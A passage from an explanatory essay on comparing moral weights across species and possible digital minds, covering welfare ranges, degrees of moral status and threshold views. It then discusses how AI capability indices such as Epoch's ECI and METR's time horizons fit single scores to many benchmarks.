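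For example, suppose a chicken's welfare range is as large as a human's on the first standard but zero on the second. The chicken's profile is (1, 0) and the human's is (1, 1), so the human dominates, but we can't tell from the profiles alone by how much. To get a moral weight, we have to combine the two values in each profile, and the result depends heavily on how much each standard counts.

| Weight on first standard | Weight on second standard | Chicken's total | Human's total | Chicken relative to human |
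|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 1 | 250 | 1 | 251 | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,001 | 99.98% |

Being 80% confident in the first standard isn't enough to settle the matter in favour of the first row, because we also need to know how much is at stake if each standard is correct. The standards themselves don't seem to provide that.

In this example the human can't rank below the chicken, whatever the weights. But some being might meet a standard that humans don't, perhaps because it has a kind of feeling we lack. If humans also met a standard that it didn't, neither would dominate the other, and even their order would depend on the weights. A later section discusses how to choose when several sets of weights are acceptable.

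### The two-envelopes problem

Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, noticed that averaging over different theories of moral weight leads to a problem similar to the two-envelope paradox. In that paradox, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and someone picks one at random. Whatever is in it, the other seems equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much. On average that is 1.25 times as much, so it seems better to switch. But by the same reasoning, it would then seem better to switch back.

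Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare range is as large as a human's and a 50% chance that it is a hundredth as large. Measured in human units, a chicken's expected range is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, so ten chickens are worth about five humans. Measured in chicken units, a human's expected range is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, so one human is worth about fifty chickens. If we can help either one human or ten chickens, the first calculation favours the chickens and the second favours the human.

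The two calculations make different assumptions about what happens if the ranges are equal.

| | Human's range fixed at 100 | Chicken's range fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the ranges are equal | human 100, chicken 100 | human 1, chicken 1 |
| If the chicken's is a hundredth | human 100, chicken 1 | human 100, chicken 1 |
| Average | human 100, chicken 50.5 | human 50.5, chicken 1 |

The columns differ only when the ranges are equal. Equal ranges mean that chickens feel a great deal if the human's range is fixed, but that humans feel very little if the chicken's range is fixed.

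One reply is that only the first of these makes sense. We know from our own experience how bad a toothache is, and learning more about chickens wouldn't change that. *Welfare and moral weights* therefore argues for measuring animals' welfare in human units, and the Rethink Priorities models do this by always setting the human welfare range at 1. Human units also avoid the risk of dividing by zero. Chickens might not be sentient, in which case their welfare range would be zero and a human's range couldn't be converted into chicken units.

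Critics object that other beings could make the same argument about us. If a human and an alien each think the other's welfare range is equally likely to be half or twice their own, each will conclude that the other is worth 1.25 times as much, and they can't both be right. Defenders of human units reply that each knows only their own feelings directly, so the two have different evidence and can reasonably reach different conclusions.

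This reply is consistent, but it needs a fixed human unit. Someone who is unsure whether a migraine is half or twice as bad as a bereavement faces the same problem within their own life, because the answer depends on which one they use as the unit. The reply also works only if the uncertainty is about facts, such as how much chickens feel, because two moral theories that value different things may not share a unit.

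Medians don't have this problem. If a chicken's median range is 0.332 of a human's, a human's is 1/0.332, or about three, times a chicken's, whichever unit we start from. But a median doesn't reflect how large the extreme values are, so it can't replace the mean in a calculation of expected welfare.

The two-envelopes problem is different from incomparability. In the example, each hypothesis about chickens gives a definite ratio, and the conflict disappears once we learn which one is true. If a chicken's welfare and a human's were incomparable, there would be no ratio to learn. Solving the two-envelopes problem would therefore not, by itself, give us a way to compare a toothache with grief.

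### The probability of sentience and the amount of welfare

Each published figure is the probability that an animal feels anything, multiplied by how much it can feel if it does (its range). An animal that is certainly sentient and has a range of 0.1 therefore gets the same number as an animal with a range of 1 and a 10% chance of being sentient. Relieving the first animal's pain certainly does some good, while relieving the second's probably does none but could do ten times as much.

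The product can also hide why one species ranks above another. Duffy's mean figures are 0.326 for chickens and 0.175 for carp, and the mean probabilities of sentience are 0.876 and 0.453. Dividing each figure by the matching probability gives ranges of roughly 0.37 for chickens and 0.39 for carp. This check is rough because it treats the two factors as independent, but it suggests that chickens rank higher mainly because they are more likely to be sentient. The table does not show that a chicken's pain is nearly four times as intense as a carp's.

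Anyone who disagrees about the probability of sentience can substitute their own. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for going below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates. The welfare range is harder to replace. If one model has a weight of 10% and gives an insect a tenth of a human's range, the insect's expected range is at least 1% of a human's, however low the other models' estimates are. A commenter on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* worries that these weights are close to arbitrary.

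### Moral weights for AI systems

Recent work has begun to produce some of the same inputs for AI. In 2025, Rethink Priorities developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. Rethink Priorities also estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) considers how helping such minds should compare with other causes, but is not highly confident in any conclusion.

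Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* defines a digital mind as an AI system with observable traits, such as agency, personality and intelligence, that make it a natural candidate for moral consideration. Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, one based on predictions of how widely people will adopt them for different uses and the other on trends in the production and efficiency of computer chips. Neither method requires that the systems feel anything, so the result is a count of candidates for moral consideration.

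To compare these candidates with humans, we also need their welfare ranges. If there were a billion digital minds, each with a 1% chance of being sentient, their combined expected weight would equal that of 100,000 humans if each had a welfare range 0.01 times a human's, and 100 million humans if each had a range 10 times a human's. The total also depends on whether we count each model, each running copy or each conversation as an individual.

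The method used for animals is a poor guide to this missing factor for AI systems. Reversal learning, which means learning to switch responses when the reward changes, is some evidence of feeling in a chicken because chickens and humans share ancestors and have partly similar brains. A short computer program can do the same, but hardly anyone would conclude that it feels pleasure. An AI system trained on human writing can also describe grief in detail whether or not it has felt any.

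It is unclear what the best and worst states of an AI system would be. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* limits a pig's capacity for welfare to what is normal for pigs, because otherwise it would include the pleasure a pig could feel if someone re-engineered its brain for bliss. Engineers change AI systems all the time, so there may be no normal condition to set the limits.

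## Whether moral status comes in ranked degrees

Rethink Priorities' moral weights assume that a unit of welfare counts equally, whoever has it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees. Suppose a person and a mouse have toothaches that are equally intense and will last equally long, and there is enough painkiller for only one. Kagan thinks it is more important to help the person, because the person's higher moral status makes the same amount of suffering count for more.

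A being's welfare range is how much it can feel, and its status multiplier is how much each unit of its welfare counts. In a review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Sebo (2019) mentions a simple formula that multiplies welfare by status. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and half a human's status, moving it from its worst state to its best counts for a quarter as much as doing the same for a human. On Kagan's view, a smaller capacity for welfare also lowers an animal's status, so it can reduce the animal's moral weight twice.

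### One status or many

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan gives the name unitarianism to the opposing view, that every being that counts morally in its own right has the same status. A unitarian can still save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because the person stands to lose decades of life and the mouse two or three years at most. Even comparing a person's toothache with a mouse's is not a clean test of whether their status differs, because the person may remember the pain for longer and so lose more welfare. Allegri (2021) points out in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that Kagan admits this difficulty.

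Unitarianism gives a total ordering of status in which everyone ties. It has an exact score, which gives everyone the same number.

Kagan defends a hierarchical view of moral status partly on the grounds that the capacities that make a being count, such as feeling and agency (having and pursuing goals), come in degrees. He argues that we should therefore expect a being with more of them to count for more, unless something prevents it.

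Kagan also argues from distribution. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains this argument with the principle that we should reduce inequalities in welfare. Most animals are much worse off than most humans, so if animals had our status, we might have to spend most of our resources on them. Kagan finds this absurd. Ouyang replies that an emperor in ancient China would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to his subjects, and that powerful people are poor judges of what they owe others. Sebo, a unitarian, also distrusts our intuitions about animals. These replies weaken the argument from distribution, but the argument from capacities doesn't depend on Kagan's intuition about resources.

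### When capacities diverge

On the argument from capacities, one animal has a higher status than another if it scores at least as high on every relevant capacity and higher on at least one. But suppose one animal scores 8 for social emotions and 4 for planning, and another scores 4 for social emotions and 8 for planning. The argument doesn't determine which has the higher status, or whether they are equal. To rank them, Kagan would need a rate at which better planning makes up for poorer social emotions.

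Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* proposed finding measurable signs of the relevant capacities and weighting them by importance. It expected this to take at least 5,000 hours. Much of that work would be reading the scientific literature on each animal. Researchers could learn from it how well an octopus plans, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give planning.

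Some capacities might even occur separately. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being could have autonomy but no welfare and still matter morally. Multiplying its welfare by its status would give zero, however high its status, so its moral importance would have to be counted some other way, for example as a right to have its choices respected.

The formula also requires statuses to be measured on a ratio scale, not just ranked. Suppose we can relieve equally bad pains in either one animal with a status of 0.9 or two animals with a status of 0.5 each. The two together count for 1, so we should help them. But if the numbers showed only the order, we could just as well square them, which gives 0.81 and 0.25. The two animals would then count for 0.5 together, and we should help the single animal instead.

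Kagan expects the best moral rules to recognise only about half a dozen levels of status. As an illustration, Kagan suggests one level for persons and five for animals:

- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

The result is a total ordering with many ties. It gives all ordinary adults the same status, although some remember or plan better than others.

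Kagan's reason for these ties is practical. He argues that moral rules should suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, who would often put animals in the wrong place if there were many levels. So the tie between squid and great apes doesn't show that their capacities are equally valuable. Placing an animal with an ape's social emotions and a rabbit's ability to plan also requires, again, weighing one capacity against another.

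Most people don't have a complete ranking of moral status. Clarke and Savulescu write in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) that standard attributions of moral status "form a partial hierarchy". People usually agree that humans rank above other animals, but no order among those animals is widely accepted.

This is evidence about what people agree on, and their agreement could be partial even if each person ranked every animal. If one person ranks dogs above octopuses and another does the reverse, their shared ranking omits that pair. To show that status itself is only partially ordered, we would need a reason to think that no way of weighing the capacities is correct.

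### What "higher status" can mean

The philosopher Dick Timmer says that beings of different moral status could differ in how strong our reasons are to protect their rights and interests, or in which rights and interests they have. A mouse and a child both have an interest in not being hurt, but the child's may count for more. A child and an adult may deserve equally strong protection but have different rights. Perhaps only children have a right to time for unstructured play, and only adults have a right to run their own lives.

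Neither of those sets of rights includes the other, so we can't rank them by inclusion. We could count the rights, but those on a short list may be more important than those on a long one. One being might also have more rights while another's rights deserve stronger protection. Timmer warns that we may then be unable to rank beings transitively. But the problem is better described as incompleteness, because the ranking by number of rights and the ranking by strength of protection can each be transitive. If "higher status" means ranking at least as high in both respects and higher in at least one, the two beings are incomparable.

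Stronger protection can take different forms. A human's interests might count a thousand times as much as a mouse's, or they might always come first, however many mice are involved. No multiplier can represent the second view, because enough mice would always outweigh the human. With a multiplier of a thousand, for example, the toothaches of 1,001 mice would outweigh one human's toothache. So a theory could rank every being by status without giving a number by which to multiply each being's welfare.

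David DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) describes two models of degrees of moral status. In one of them, the unequal consideration model, the same pain counts for more in a human than in a lizard. This model can have two tiers, with persons above all other sentient animals, or a sliding scale on which status rises with mental complexity. The two-tier version is a total ordering, but it only requires us to know whether each being is a person. The sliding scale needs a place for every being. If it left dolphins and apes unranked, we couldn't use it to decide whose pain to relieve when we can help only one of them.

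In DeGrazia's unequal interests model, equal interests count equally, but some beings have more at stake. Death usually harms a person more than a mouse, so killing the person is usually worse. DeGrazia calls such interests "noncomparable", meaning only that the person's interest is clearly greater and the two are too different to deserve equal weight. The model doesn't require a total ordering of beings, because we have to compare only the interests that conflict in a particular choice, and we may be able to compare only some of those. Allegri argues that the model differs from one form of unitarianism only in name.

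In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) combine equal consideration with three levels of rights. Persons, who understand their lives as a story, have rights that protect them from being sacrificed for the greater good. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override. Sentient beings without self-awareness have no such rights, though their pain counts as much as anyone's. On this view, a mouse without self-awareness ranks below a person in rights but equal to a person in consideration.

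McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, suggests that most people believe the reasons not to kill animals are weaker than the reasons not to kill persons, but are ambivalent about whether the same is true of causing suffering. If moral status were a single score, the reasons would have to be weaker for animals in both cases or in neither.

### Refusing to compare persons

Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, argues that moral reasoning cannot rely on any comparison of the value of persons, even the claim that they are equal. In Walden's main example, Helen can save either one person, A, or two others, B and C. She might reason that all three have equal value, so B and C together have more value than A, and she should save them. Walden objects to Helen's first step, comparing the value of individuals, while critics usually object to the next step, adding up the value of different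 people.

The argument starts with what Walden calls a rigid activity, one that only particular people can do together. If two friends plan an afternoon's sail, it makes no sense to ask who else would be a better partner for that sail, because a sail with somebody else would be a different sail. According to Walden, comparing a person's value with something else's commits us to a view about when we would exchange one for the other, so we have to assume that we might be without that person. But planning a rigid activity assumes that the person takes part, so we can't make the comparison as part of the planning.

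Walden thinks moral reasoning is also a rigid activity, because it involves being answerable to particular people. Someone who wants to borrow Greg's car without permission has to answer to Greg, and nobody else can take his place. Likewise, A, B and C are Helen's partners in working out what she ought to do, so she can't compare their value while working it out.

Walden allows that persons may have equal value, and denies only that moral reasoning can use this fact. This position differs from incomparability as defined earlier, because there could be a total ordering of persons that we are not allowed to rely on.

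The inference from taking part in an activity to being irreplaceable is doubtful. Walden considers sailors who discuss what they will do if one of them dies, and replies that they are discussing a different activity, the voyage of the survivors. Helen could apparently do the same. She can answer to A now while recognising that A may be dead in an hour. The comparison requires only that possibility.

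Now suppose that Helen can save either one person or a million. Almost everyone would save the million, and it would count heavily against Walden's view if she had no reason to. The view allows her to save them but rules out several common justifications. For example, some philosophers argue that if we can save either A or both B and C, A's claim and B's balance each other, so C's breaks the tie. Walden rejects this argument because it assumes that A and B are equal. Walden also rejects the argument that Helen should flip a coin because everyone has equal value. A bare rule against treating people differently wouldn't tell her what to do either, because a coin flip, a lottery and many other procedures satisfy it.

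At least one justification for saving the larger group still seems to hold. Suppose the three people agree on a rule before they know where they will be, and each is equally likely to end up alone. Saving the pair gives each person a two-in-three chance of survival, while flipping a coin gives each a one-in-two chance. Each can therefore prefer saving the pair by comparing only their own chances, not anyone's value. With a million and one people, the chances are almost 100% and 50%. This reasoning doesn't help if A knew all along who would be alone, but it shows that the number of people can matter even if we don't rank them.

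Walden's thesis also covers comparisons between persons and everything else, including mice and rocks. But it doesn't rule out ranking one animal above another, as long as neither is a person. This is almost the reverse of the common view that Clarke and Savulescu describe, in which humans rank above animals but there is no settled order among the animals.

### Cut-offs and the objection that they are arbitrary

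On a threshold view, every being with enough of some capacity has full moral status. This requires only a cut-off, even if the capacity has several parts. Suppose a being has full moral status if it scores at least 5 for both planning and self-awareness. Beings with scores of (9, 5) and (5, 9) both pass, and we don't have to decide which ranks higher. A fully graded view requires us to rank them, and it also implies that adults with different capacities have different moral statuses.

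The usual objection to a threshold for moral status is that any cut-off is arbitrary. If a score of 5 is enough, why isn't 4.9? A common reply is that the threshold is vague, with clear cases on both sides and unclear ones in between. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) object that the unclear zone must have edges too, and that these would be just as arbitrary. A defender could say that the edges are also vague. But we would still have to decide how to treat a being in the zone, and the difference between full and lower status may be very large.

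We could avoid choosing a level of autonomy by giving equal status to every being with any autonomy at all. Floris and Timmer borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a being makes one simple choice per decade, such as to have lunch now, and only three in its life. That being would then have the same status as an adult human.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, concludes that equal status must depend on a property that a being either has or lacks, and tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. This criterion would avoid the objection if consciousness has a sharp boundary. But it would give full status to every conscious animal, which is close to unitarianism.

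Floris and Timmer instead accept that the threshold is arbitrary and argue that it should therefore make only a moderate difference to moral status. In their example, the threshold is 5, a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child scores 6 and an adult scores 10. The child can have a somewhat higher status than the dolphin, but not a much higher one, because we have no good reason to put the threshold exactly between them. A being above the threshold can rank much higher than one below it only if at least one of them is far from the threshold. The child could therefore rank far above a mouse, which scores well below 5.

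If the child ranks only moderately above the dolphin, the adult cannot both have the same status as the child and rank far above the dolphin. Floris and Timmer keep the equality of persons and give up the claim that persons have a much higher status than all other animals.

Floris and Timmer's reply requires more measurement than the threshold it defends. To apply an ordinary cut-off, we only need to know which side of the line a being is on. Their reply also requires knowing how far the being is from the line, so the capacity must be measured on at least an interval scale. If the capacity combines planning and self-awareness, they also need to know how much planning makes up for a given lack of self-awareness, which the cut-off of 5 for each didn't require.

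## How an AI capability index fits one number to many tests

A capability index for AI also has to combine different abilities, but its designers can work from thousands of test results. Most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't show long-run progress, because one that is hard for today's best AI models is too hard for all the older ones, and one that suited the older models is now too easy. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

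### One capability value for each AI model

The method is adapted from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they predict the AI model's score on the benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

*predicted score* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

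If an AI model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As capability increases, the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens near 0% and 100%.

The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability in the middle of the curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

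A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The missing scores don't prevent comparison, because if models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, B's results link A to C.

The original method minimised the squared errors of the predictions. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values. For example, Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. This interval reflects uncertainty about where Gemini 3 Pro belongs on the scale, but not about whether a single scale exists, because the formula assumes one.

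The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. We could add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and every prediction would stay the same. These are the changes an interval scale permits, so if the formula is right, differences between capabilities are meaningful but ratios are not. Epoch AI fixes the zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

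Even the differences between AI models' capability scores depend on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained 87% of the variation in test scores, compared with 86% for the S-shaped curve. The two shapes can space the same models differently, and the data give little reason to prefer either spacing.

### When two AI models swap places

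Suppose a coding test and an image test both have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. Model P is better at coding, and Model Q is better with images.

| | Coding score | Image score | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | 50% | 149.7 |
| Model Q | 50% | 62% | 147.4 |

Coding scores alone would give P a capability of about 155 and Q 145, while image scores alone would give P 145 and Q about 150. But the index gives each AI model only one capability, and because the two tests have identical curves, that capability predicts the same score on both. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the model's two scores, which is 61.5% for P and 56% for Q. Solving the formula for *C* gives the capabilities in the table.

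Neither AI model does better than the other on every test, but the fit ranks P higher. It predicts that P will beat Q on images by 61.5% to 56%, but Q actually wins by 62% to 50%. We can see this error by comparing the predictions with the scores, but not by looking only at the fitted capabilities.

The order also depends on the slopes. If we keep the same scores but give the coding test WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and the image test ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the fitted capabilities become 146.5 for P and 147.0 for Q, so Q now ranks higher. On a steep benchmark, a small change in capability changes the predicted score a lot, so the fit has to stay close to the actual score there. The slopes therefore act much like the weights in a weighted sum, though they are less arbitrary in one way because they are estimated from data. But a slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates AI models, not how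 much coding ability makes up for a lack of visual ability.

The index also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

The index's main assumption is that a single number cleanly captures an AI model's capabilities. Its developers write that this is "of course not the case", and that they used one number to see whether the simplest version would give informative results.

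### A second pattern in the scores

Real AI models also differ in their strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI model can fix problems in real software, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

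Most of the predictions were good, however. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to these data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between AI models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives the benchmarks positive weights of similar size, so it looks like general capability.

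The next component is only borderline statistically significant. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with poor vision and maths, though its largest positive weights are on tests of office work and computer use. Its largest negative weights are on tests of understanding video, visual physics and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness". GPT-5 is among the five lowest.

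A higher Claudiness score does not mean that an AI model is better. A model that improved at understanding video, and stayed the same at everything else, would score lower on Claudiness. To check whether one model dominates another, we have to compare their skills rather than these components.

The post offers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want AI models that can do everything and developers work on every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

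This difference affects whether AI models can be ranked. In the deep world, there is something for the index to measure, and P's poor image score might be noise. In the contingent world, the index works more like the Glasgow Coma Scale total, which is useful because most patients follow a similar path. A developer that concentrated on one skill could produce a model that departs from the usual path. The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

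### One factor or several

We can test the assumption of a single ability more directly with answers to individual questions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 AI models submitted to a public leaderboard up to March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks covered general knowledge, instruction following, maths and several kinds of reasoning. The paper compares statistical models that explain the answers by different numbers of underlying abilities, or factors. The table gives results for five of these statistical models.

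| Assumed structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| A general ability and six separate ones | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

RMSEA measures how badly a structure fits the correlations between answers, and researchers traditionally count 0.06 or less as a close fit. CFI measures how much better the structure fits than a model in which the answers are unrelated, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. AUC measures how well the structure predicts answers that were left out of the fit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

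One general ability explains the correlations far better than six unrelated abilities do, so there is a strong common factor. The one-ability structure just meets the usual standard for RMSEA but falls well short on CFI. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark improves all three statistics, but CFI still reaches only 0.80, so some of the correlations between questions remain unexplained. Hardy and colleagues caution that the usual standards were developed for much smaller datasets, which is a reason to pay more attention to how the structures compare than to whether each one meets the standards.

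The extra factors may not match the skills the benchmarks are named for. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Other researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. According to the blog, factors are hard to interpret unless the tests cover all the relevant abilities.

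AI models may still be comparable even if their test scores reflect several factors. Ranking them by the general factor alone would give a total ordering, but it would leave out some differences that users care about. In these data, models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction following and lower on the one specific to a kind of informal reasoning. The leaderboard data can't prove that the training caused either difference. Even if the training did, someone would still have to decide whether it makes a model more capable overall.

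Ranking AI models by the general factor also gives a different order from the leaderboard's. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.86, but only one model is in the top 1% of both.

### What a correlation of 0.84 shows

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, tried to reproduce Epoch's ranking from different data. They collected 923,158 records of AI models attempting tasks from 30 benchmarks and fitted a Rasch model, the kind that fitted the Glasgow Coma Scale badly. Unlike Epoch's formula, a Rasch model has no slopes. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's across the 74 AI models that appeared in both. The correlation was 0.85 for coding (56 models) and 0.84 for maths (63 models).

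This is good evidence that Epoch's ranking doesn't depend much on the details of its formula or its exact list of benchmarks. But both methods assume a single scale, so their agreement can't confirm that there is one.

The correlation can be high even when many important pairs have no order. Suppose, for example, that developers release two AI models in each of three years, one better at coding and the other better with images.

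| Year | Coding specialist (coding, images) | Image specialist (coding, images) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| 3 | (6, 5) | (5, 6) |

Each AI model dominates every model from earlier years, but neither of the two models from the same year dominates the other. Suppose one researcher's index counts coding twice and another's counts images twice. The correlation between their rankings is 0.83. The rankings agree on all 12 pairs from different years but disagree on all three pairs from the same year, the pairs that would matter most to someone choosing a new AI model.

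Real data have the same feature. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and benchmarks from different categories agree nearly as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). This supports using a general index. But Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the AI models span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

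Two rankings can also agree less than their correlation suggests. Hardy and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.86, which depends on how far each AI model moves between the two rankings. They also report a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which depends on how many pairs of models keep the same order. Ignoring ties, the Kendall figure means the two rankings put about 17% of pairs in opposite orders.

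### A weighted average and a time horizon

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than Epoch's because it is a weighted average of results on a fixed set of tests and needs no estimates of difficulty or slope. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and gave Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, a score of 20, about 40 points below the two Gemini 4 models.

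In a weighted average, going from 45% to 55% on a test counts as much as going from 85% to 95%. In Epoch's formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the first improvement corresponds to 4 points of capability and the second to 12. Neither treatment is obviously right, because the last few questions may be much harder than the others, or they may just contain mistakes.

An average also makes its trade-offs explicit. Gemini 4 Neon leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 4 points on coding and trails by 0.4 on visual reasoning. If these were the only two tests, Neon would come first unless visual reasoning had more than ten times the weight of coding. Almost any reasonable weights would favour Neon on these results, even though it trails on one test. The index leaves out whatever its tests don't cover, and the overall number doesn't show which tests a model did well on.

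METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. METR finds out how long various tasks take skilled people, then tests which of them an AI model can complete. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public AI models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

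An AI model with twice the time horizon of another is not necessarily twice as capable. Time horizons rank every AI model, but the order can depend on the success rate we choose. Suppose Model A completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, while Model B completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks. B has the longer time horizon at a 50% success rate. But if success falls along an S-shaped curve as task length doubles, A's horizon at 80% is about two hours and B's is about 14 minutes. A is the better choice for someone who needs reliable work on short tasks.

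METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure skill with images, for example, unless a task requires it. It also treats tasks of the same length as similar, though one may need specialist knowledge and another mostly patience.

Despite these differences, time horizons and Epoch's approach give similar results. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This suggests that the AI models they compared were improving at many things together. As in the example of the specialists, this correlation is less informative about two AI models released at the same time.

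### Tracking progress

A single number is most useful for following the best AI models over several years. Ho and colleagues found that the highest capability score rose by 0.55 a year on their original scale, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, and in 95% of these runs the yearly rise was between 0.43 and 0.64. The finding of rapid improvement therefore doesn't depend on a particular mix of benchmarks.

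To check whether developers train their AI models to do well on popular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The index can also help researchers compare large groups of AI models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used it to check whether academic researchers were testing up-to-date models. Across 12,668 papers, the models tested were typically 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. With so many papers, a few doubtful rankings of similar models would hardly affect the conclusion that researchers often test outdated ones.

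Claims about the speed of progress require more, because they compare gains at different points on the scale. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other AI models. This shows a speed-up only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

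The spacing may not be so reliable. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to measure how fast the price of AI falls when capability is held constant. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchored the scale showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving out these six hardly changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from about 53% to about 30% under one common way of handling measurement error. An index can therefore be reliable as an ordinal scale but not as an interval scale.

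Time horizons provide a partial check on the speed-up. Epoch AI reports that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that time horizons show an acceleration of 40% later that year. Both measures suggest that progress sped up, but by different amounts. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting such changes found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

An overall trend can also hide uneven progress. Krsteski and colleagues took the best result on each task by any AI model released so far and averaged these results. By 2026 the average was 0.97 for calling software functions, 0.80 for programming and 0.57 for office work.

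### Choosing between specialised AI models

A general index can be misleading for choosing an AI model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. In the earlier example, someone who wants to sort photographs should choose Q, although P has the higher fitted capability.

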